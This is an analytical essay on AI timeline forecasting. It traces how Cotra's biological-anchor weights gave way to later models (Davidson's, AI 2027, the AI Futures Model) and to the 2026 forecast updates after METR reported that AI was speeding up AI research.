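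In his dialogue, Yudkowsky argues that uncertainty alone is no reason to move toward a particular forecast. A character called Humbali says that anyone who might be wrong should move toward Open Philanthropy's forecast because it is more spread out, and so less confident. Yudkowsky responds with a far wider forecast whose median is 50,000 years from now. It implies about a 99% chance of no AGI in the next thousand years, which even Humbali finds overconfident. A wide distribution can therefore imply confident predictions. Somebody should move toward Cotra's median only if her model is evidence for it.

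The argument resumed in December 2025, when Yudkowsky posted *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He accused Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism movement of reaching bad timelines through invalid reasoning and letting those timelines control funding. By his own summary, his old reply to Cotra was "You don't know, I don't know", and then that her premises were clearly false.

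One participant in the discussion of the post defended biological anchors as a bad way to predict timelines but better than every alternative, while agreeing that the argument was "kind of crazy" in an absolute sense. Another replied that being the best available argument isn't enough. A detailed but improbable model is still an unlikely hypothesis, and adding one to a mixture barely changes the combined forecast. The existence of such an argument isn't much evidence either, since people can produce weak arguments for almost any date.

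How far this goes depends on v. Suppose someone who ignores Cotra's model gives a 10% chance of TAI by 2050, while the model gives 47%:

| Probability that the framework is sound | Combined probability of TAI by 2050 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 12% |
| 50% | 29% |
| 80% | 40% |

The defender gave the framework a "medium" chance of being a generally good way to think about the subject, which would make it a large part of the total. He also argued that someone who starts with only vague opinions can reasonably learn a lot from an error-prone argument. The two participants agreed about the arithmetic but disagreed about the value of v, which neither could measure.

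The defender's main worry was Cotra's assumption that human technology falls short of nature by a similar factor in different fields. He suggested comparing more artefacts with their natural counterparts, deciding in advance how to measure them, and repeating the comparison for 1950 and 2000 to see whether the gap closes at a similar rate in each field. If it did, he would trust the framework much more. These checks would be more informative than further argument about whether Medium Horizon deserves a weight of 20% or 30%.

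Track records have not settled the matter. Another participant thought it unclear that Cotra's timelines had aged worse than Yudkowsky's, since Yudkowsky had made an even-odds bet in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by January 2030. Others recalled that the tournament's superforecasters had greatly underestimated spending, expecting the largest training run to cost only $300 million even in 2050. Their error is better evidence for Cotra's view of spending than for her anchors.

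A modest weight can still matter for decisions. Cotra's affordability curve reaches about 18% by 2036. Someone who gives the framework a 50% chance of being right, and otherwise sees no chance of TAI by then, gets 9%, just under the 10% that Karnofsky considered the lowest reasonable figure.

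## How later models replaced the weights

Later forecasters mostly stopped weighting biological hypotheses, but they still didn't know how much computation advanced AI would take. They therefore had to use other parts of their models to represent the uncertainty that Cotra had expressed through her weights, and Cotra was among the first to do so.

### Cotra's revision of 2022

In 2022 Cotra published new probabilities for TAI: 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by about 2040 and 60% by 2050. Her most important change was to require less of the first transformative system. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research, but she now thought automating most machine learning research would be enough. For example, if people would need ten years to learn how to train an AI scientist, AI systems that made the field ten times as fast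 would reduce that to one year.

Automating one field should take a smaller model than automating all of them, and Cotra thought AI development was particularly suited to training on short tasks, so she lowered both model size and horizon length. She had favoured long horizons because she thought a transformative model must learn new skills as efficiently as a person does. Two years later, she changed her mind because she thought the first transformative systems could do without this ability, though she had seen little evidence that training it would take less compute than she had expected. The weights on the horizon hypotheses thus depend on which tasks the forecaster has in mind, as well as on evidence about training.

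Cotra also added a separate anchor called "GPT-N", meaning a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain, and put significant weight on it. A language model that learns to predict the next word has a horizon of about 1 second, at the bottom of the Short Horizon range. Horizons under three seconds previously had about 16% of that hypothesis's 20% weight, or 3% in all. The anchor concerns only the amount of computation, so developers could add other kinds of training if these used far less computation. On her 2020 figures, its median would be about 10³⁰ FLOP, between the medians for Lifetime and Short Horizon.

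Cotra gave no full set of new weights, so we don't know how much GPT-N received or which hypotheses lost it. In the simplified mixture, the second question matters a great deal. The table shows exponents, as before:

| Weights | 10% point | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's original weights | 29.0 | 35.0 |
| 10 points from Short Horizon to GPT-N | 28.7 | 35.0 |
| 10 points from Long Horizon to GPT-N | 28.2 | 34.0 |

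Adding GPT-N affects only the early tail if its weight comes from Short Horizon, but it lowers the median by a factor of ten if the weight comes from Long Horizon.

The addition also exposes a bias in the original list. Cotra had reserved her unassigned 10% for very high compute requirements, which left nothing for a low-compute route that she had overlooked or underrated. When she began to take such a route more seriously, its weight had to come from the other hypotheses.

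The new probabilities can't be traced back to weights either. Cotra had also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed. On her trends for the 2030s, that alone would move the forecast about two years earlier. Her figures also look more like separate judgements than the output of rerunning the model. They imply that if TAI hasn't arrived by 2036, it has a 23% chance of arriving in the next four years, but if it hasn't arrived by 2040, it has only a 20% chance of arriving in the next ten. When readers pointed out this abrupt drop, Cotra replied that the spending boom could not last, though she agreed that more reflection would probably shift the numbers.

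### A single requirement and a gap

Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which Crox later reran, starts from a single requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which accompanied a later forecasting model, Davidson determined this requirement by the same method as Bio Anchors. The biological hypotheses therefore still influence the requirement, but they are combined into one value before the simulation starts.

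Davidson added a second quantity, the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them. The gap matters because AI starts to speed up its own development while it is still being crossed:

1. Effective compute determines what share of research tasks AI can do.
2. That share, together with the computing power available for running AIs and experiments, determines how much research gets done.
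3. More research makes software more efficient, though each further improvement takes more effort than the last.
4. Multiplying software efficiency by training computation gives the new level of effective compute, and the cycle repeats.

In Cotra's model, the amount of computation that developers can buy follows the same path however much TAI requires. In Davidson's model, that path depends on the requirement, because partial automation speeds up progress. Suppose AI can do a fifth of the tasks with 4 orders of magnitude less compute than full automation takes. If full automation takes 10³⁶ FLOP, progress speeds up from 10³² FLOP. If it takes 10³² FLOP, the speed-up starts at 10²⁸. The requirement therefore affects how fast progress is as well as how much is needed, so a forecaster has to simulate each value of it separately and can't compare a whole distribution with one supply curve.

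The gap also covers part of the disagreement that forecasters used to express through the horizon weights. At 0.42 OOM a year, Cotra's trend from 2025, a gap of 4 OOM takes nine and a half years to cross. If AI doubles the average pace, it takes less than five. Two forecasters who agree on 10³⁶ FLOP can therefore still have timelines that differ by years.

### One wide curve

Matthew Barnett, who had objected to Cotra's fixed trends for prices and spending, based his 2023 framework on text instead of brains, drawing on a method that Epoch calls the direct approach. Scaling laws predict how a language model's errors shrink as training computation grows. The errors that more training could remove measure how far the model's text still differs from human text. The smaller these errors are, the more text an ideal judge must read to tell the two apart.

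Suppose each word-piece gives the judge 0.01 units of evidence, in natural logarithms. Moving from even odds to nine to one takes ln 9, or about 2.2 units, which is roughly 220 word-pieces. A forecaster can decide that a transformative model's writing should stay indistinguishable from a person's over the length of a research paper, then use the scaling law to find the computation needed. Barnett treated the result as an upper limit, since a system could do valuable research before its writing met that standard. The forecaster still has to judge how long the text should be and how far human readers fall short of an ideal judge, and uncertainty about these choices gives one continuous distribution.

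GATE, a 2025 Epoch model that simulates the wider economy along with AI development, marked a return to compute requirements based on biology. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* groups GATE's requirement with Davidson's and Cotra's, and reports a date of 2034 with GATE's median settings.

Replacing the mixture with one curve loses surprisingly little of its shape. The simplified mixture of the six hypotheses, without the unassigned weight, has a mean of 34.6 and a standard deviation of 4.6 OOM. A single bell curve with the same two numbers gives almost the same cumulative probabilities:

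| Requirement at most | Six hypotheses | One bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁹ FLOP | 11% | 11% |
| 10³³ FLOP | 38% | 36% |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 63% | 62% |
| 10⁴¹ FLOP | 91% | 92% |

The single curve is also easier to use in a simulation with feedback, because each run needs a new value of the requirement. And with a single curve, the forecaster doesn't have to choose between a weight of 20% and 30% for Medium Horizon when the evidence fits both.

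A single curve is harder to update than Cotra's six weighted hypotheses, because it doesn't show how far new evidence should move it. If researchers showed that long horizons were unnecessary, a forecaster using Cotra's structure could remove Long Horizon and rescale the other weights, which would lower the mean by 0.7 OOM. Most of the value of the six hypotheses lay in showing what evidence should move the forecast, since there are more direct ways to produce a bell curve.

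### A choice between growth curves

*AI 2027* brought back a discrete choice in April 2025. It is a detailed scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo. The timelines model behind it forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, which is roughly an AI that could match a company's programmers if there were 30 times as many of them, each as good as the best and working 30 times as fast.

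One version of the model extrapolates from METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete, where length is the time a task takes people. Growth is exponential if every doubling of this length takes the same time, and superexponential if each doubling takes less time than the one before. Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, cites a 45% probability for the superexponential case. This probability is again a weight on a hypothesis, but the competing hypotheses are now about the shape of a trend.

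The blogger titotal argued that this choice carries much of the result. In the superexponential version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the previous one. If the first takes T, all future doublings together take

**T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T**

On the superexponential curve, task length becomes infinite after 40 months if the first doubling takes four months, whatever the starting length. If today's AI could only do tasks a thousand times shorter than it actually can, an exponential forecast would include ten more doublings and give a date 40 months later. The date at which the superexponential curve becomes infinite wouldn't change. Once a forecaster has chosen this curve, measurements of what AI can do today have little influence on the forecast.

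Lifland accepted some of titotal's criticisms, disagreed about method, and promised several changes to the write-up. By July 2025, corrections to the model had helped move his own median for AI that outperforms top experts from 2031 to 2033. The group kept its main argument for superexponential growth, that some future AI will outperform people on tasks of every length. That AI's task length would be infinite, so the trend must reach infinity in finite time. This is a reason to expect the curve to bend upward eventually, but not to prefer 10% per doubling to 3% or to think that the bend has already started.

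With median parameters, the model predicts a superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth is superexponential and in September 2028 if it is exponential. The dates are 20 months apart, so moving 10 percentage points of weight from one case to the other shifts the average by two months. That is a large effect for a forecast only two or three years ahead, and titotal was right to single it out.

A bigger error lay elsewhere, though. When the group rebuilt the model in December 2025, the median run reached a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the old superexponential run, even though growth in the new run was also superexponential. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the delay as follows:

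| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI in AI research before the milestone | About 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | About 1 year |
| Updated parameters, mostly for the task-length trend | About 1 year |

The old model implicitly assumed that software never gets harder to improve, and a bug exaggerated how much early AI systems would help. None of the model's weights or ranges accounted for the possibility of such mistakes, so its distribution was too narrow. Choosing either of the two curves could not have fixed this.

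### From task length to a compute requirement

The rebuilt version, called the AI Futures Model, again has a requirement in effective compute, but takes it from the performance of existing systems. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would sooner lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The model finds the requirement in four steps:

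1. It starts from METR's trend in task length by release date.
2. It estimates how effective compute grew over the same period, and so converts the trend into one of task length by effective compute.
3. It extends that trend to the task length that an Automated Coder would need. The effective compute at that point is the requirement.
4. It then sets the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute, so that the share fits today's speed-up and becomes complete at the requirement.

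From there the simulation works much like Davidson's. One of the developers has said that the requirement could have come from Bio Anchors instead, and that they would have liked to include other methods for robustness.

Suppose the next doubling of task length takes d OOM of effective compute, and each later doubling takes b times as much as the one before. Then n doublings take

**d × (1 − bⁿ) / (1 − b)**

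or simply d × n if b is exactly 1. A value of b below 1 gives superexponential growth, so the two rival curves of *AI 2027* have become two settings of one continuous parameter.

For an example, let AI now be able to do tasks of eight hours. A working year of 2,000 hours is about 8 doublings away and three working years are about 9.6. If the next doubling takes 0.34 OOM, which is four months at the recent growth rate of 1.03 OOM a year, the additional effective compute needed is:

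| Value of b | Tasks of one year | Tasks of three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.9 OOM | 2.2 OOM |
| 1 | 2.7 OOM | 3.3 OOM |
| 1.1 | 3.9 OOM | 5.1 OOM |

All these distances are small compared with the 13 OOM between Cotra's lowest and highest medians. Measurements of real systems have removed most of the old disagreement about scale, and the remaining disagreement is about how to extrapolate a trend.

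METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing the difficulty parameter alone can move the full model's date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In the full model, computing power grows more slowly over time and research speeds up as AI improves, so a modest change in difficulty can change the date a lot. The simpler model has 8 parameters instead of 33. It doesn't use task length, because task length may be too poorly defined to determine how fast it accelerates.

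Kokotajlo's own settings are less sensitive. With a pure exponential trend and everything else fixed, his date for the Automated Coder moves five years later, to 2034. If he also uses the faster trend since 2024, with a doubling every four months, the date becomes 2030. He doubted that the other parameters should stay fixed, because a different curve also changes what a given task length means.

The required task length has no firm basis either. Kokotajlo wondered whether AI that succeeds at 80% of month-long tasks would be enough, or whether the tasks should be a hundred years long. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he reduced his estimate of the required length from three years to one, based on judgement. If the task length AI can handle keeps doubling every four months, that change brings the forecast forward by a little over six months. His median for the Automated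 Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly for other reasons.

### Corrections outside the model

The developers adjust the model's output to reach their own forecasts. In December 2025, Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, but his stated median was mid-2032. He also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. He made these changes mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. Kokotajlo moved his median from 2029 to 2030, although his intuition was that full automation of coding was less than five years away.

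Lifland had made the same kind of correction to the *AI 2027* model. The model's forecast for a superhuman coder was December 2028, while his own was 2030. After the rebuild, he thought 2030 looked more accurate. This is some evidence that his corrections were useful, though he was comparing his forecast with another forecast rather than with an outcome.

Brendan Halstead, another of the developers, made a correction in August 2026 that closely resembles Cotra's unassigned weight. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035, and he reduced these to 60% and 80%. Multiplying the whole curve by seven-eighths would have given 61% and 79%, so he in effect reserved about one-eighth for the possibility that the model is missing something. Unlike Cotra's 10%, which was part of her calculation and which anyone could change, Halstead's allowance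 is outside the calculation, so a reader who uses the model without reading his explanation gets the higher figures.

The group had been inconsistent about whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. In August 2026 it decided that its forecasts would from then on assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. That makes the forecasts clearer, but anyone who wants to predict the actual date has to estimate the chance of a slowdown themselves.

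### Weights on three methods

The August revision also brought back an explicit mixture. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that it was unclear what task length, if any, corresponds to an Automated Coder. They added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on revenue and the other on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Each researcher then assigned weights to the three methods.

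The uplift method has a simple form. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the quantity to extrapolate is the uplift minus 1. If u is today's uplift, U the uplift at the milestone and D the doubling time,

**time remaining = D × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]**

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Changing one estimate at a time from August 2026 gives:

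| Estimates | Time remaining | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Uplift of 32 needed instead of 20 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift today of only 1.04 | 44 months | Spring 2030 |

The threshold, the weakest part of the task-length method, now matters little. The figure of 32 comes from the full model's median case. Today's uplift matters more, but it is hard to measure. Kokotajlo took 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible value. Anthropic employees in a survey estimated 4 on average, which he suspected was too high. A constant exaggeration would affect the estimated growth rate less than the level, but a growing one would distort both.

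For the revenue method, AI Futures Project fitted a leading company's annual revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines many benchmarks. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the ECI. The forecasters then guessed how much a company would earn when it reached the milestone. They also assumed that revenue growth would soon slow, and used a current growth rate of five to seven times a year, although Anthropic's had been ten times a year.

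All three methods gave similar dates, so changing their weights would hardly change the combined forecast. Cotra's weights mattered because her anchors were far apart. Kokotajlo saw the agreement as some reason for more confidence, and said he had guessed the parameters without working out the results.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks. The same people chose all the parameters, and they acknowledge in a footnote that they may have been biased toward their existing views. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters. The methods also share the rest of the simulation, including its assumptions about how computing power will grow and how much AI helps research. They can therefore agree and all be wrong, much as an error about the brain would affect all six of Cotra's hypotheses.

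### The surprise of November 2026

Within three months, new evidence pointed to such a shared error. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not have found anything from 1.3 to 3 times surprising, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of the August model, with Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Changing the weights on the three methods would not have corrected the forecast, because all three used the same account of how AI speeds up research.

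The group had also been comparing events with *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario. In August it judged that progress was going at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. In November it estimated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

The new forecasts concern a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Lifland and colleagues used several simple extrapolations as well as the AI Futures Model:

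| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in how much employees say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

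The first row uses a version of Bayes' rule. The model produces many possible histories from random parameter values, and the forecasters discard those that conflict with METR's estimate. The remaining histories determine the new weights, so the forecasters don't have to choose them by hand. But with Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 4% of histories would have reached the observed speed-up, so the forecast depends on combinations of parameters that its developers had considered very unlikely. If the model's structure is wrong, filtering only selects the histories that happen to fit best and leaves the structure unchanged.

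The result also depends on the filter. Requiring the histories to have a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026 as well moves the date later, because those histories usually show a slower rise. The forecasters began looking for the cause of the error in both the parameters and the structure, but reached no firm conclusion. They had already compared the model with the simple extrapolations, which is sensible when a model's prediction has just proved wrong. Most of those extrapolations leave out further acceleration from automation, so their agreement on 2027 doesn't come from the feedback loop that had failed.

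All of them now think the SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually every cognitive task will arrive before 2028. In August Lifland again added time for unknown mistakes, though less than before. By this standard that made his forecast worse, because unknown mistakes can make a date too late as easily as too early.

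Other forecasters mostly agreed about the direction. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, updated strongly toward earlier automation of AI research and moderately toward an intelligence explosion after it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also warned that under exponential growth, small differences in the rate of acceleration can become dramatic differences in timing. This is a good reason to treat February 2027 as approximate.

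Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. Going from there to superiority in every field might require data from outside AI research, which could take a long time to collect. People with long timelines usually have this step in mind, and more data from inside AI companies can't easily resolve the objection. The AI Futures Model treats the step as a further stage of the same research process. A forecaster who gave that assumption an even chance of being wrong, and expected the step to take years if it was, would have to cut a 50% forecast for 2027 to about 25%. They would again be weighting two rival hypotheses by judgement, this time about what happens after AI research is automated.
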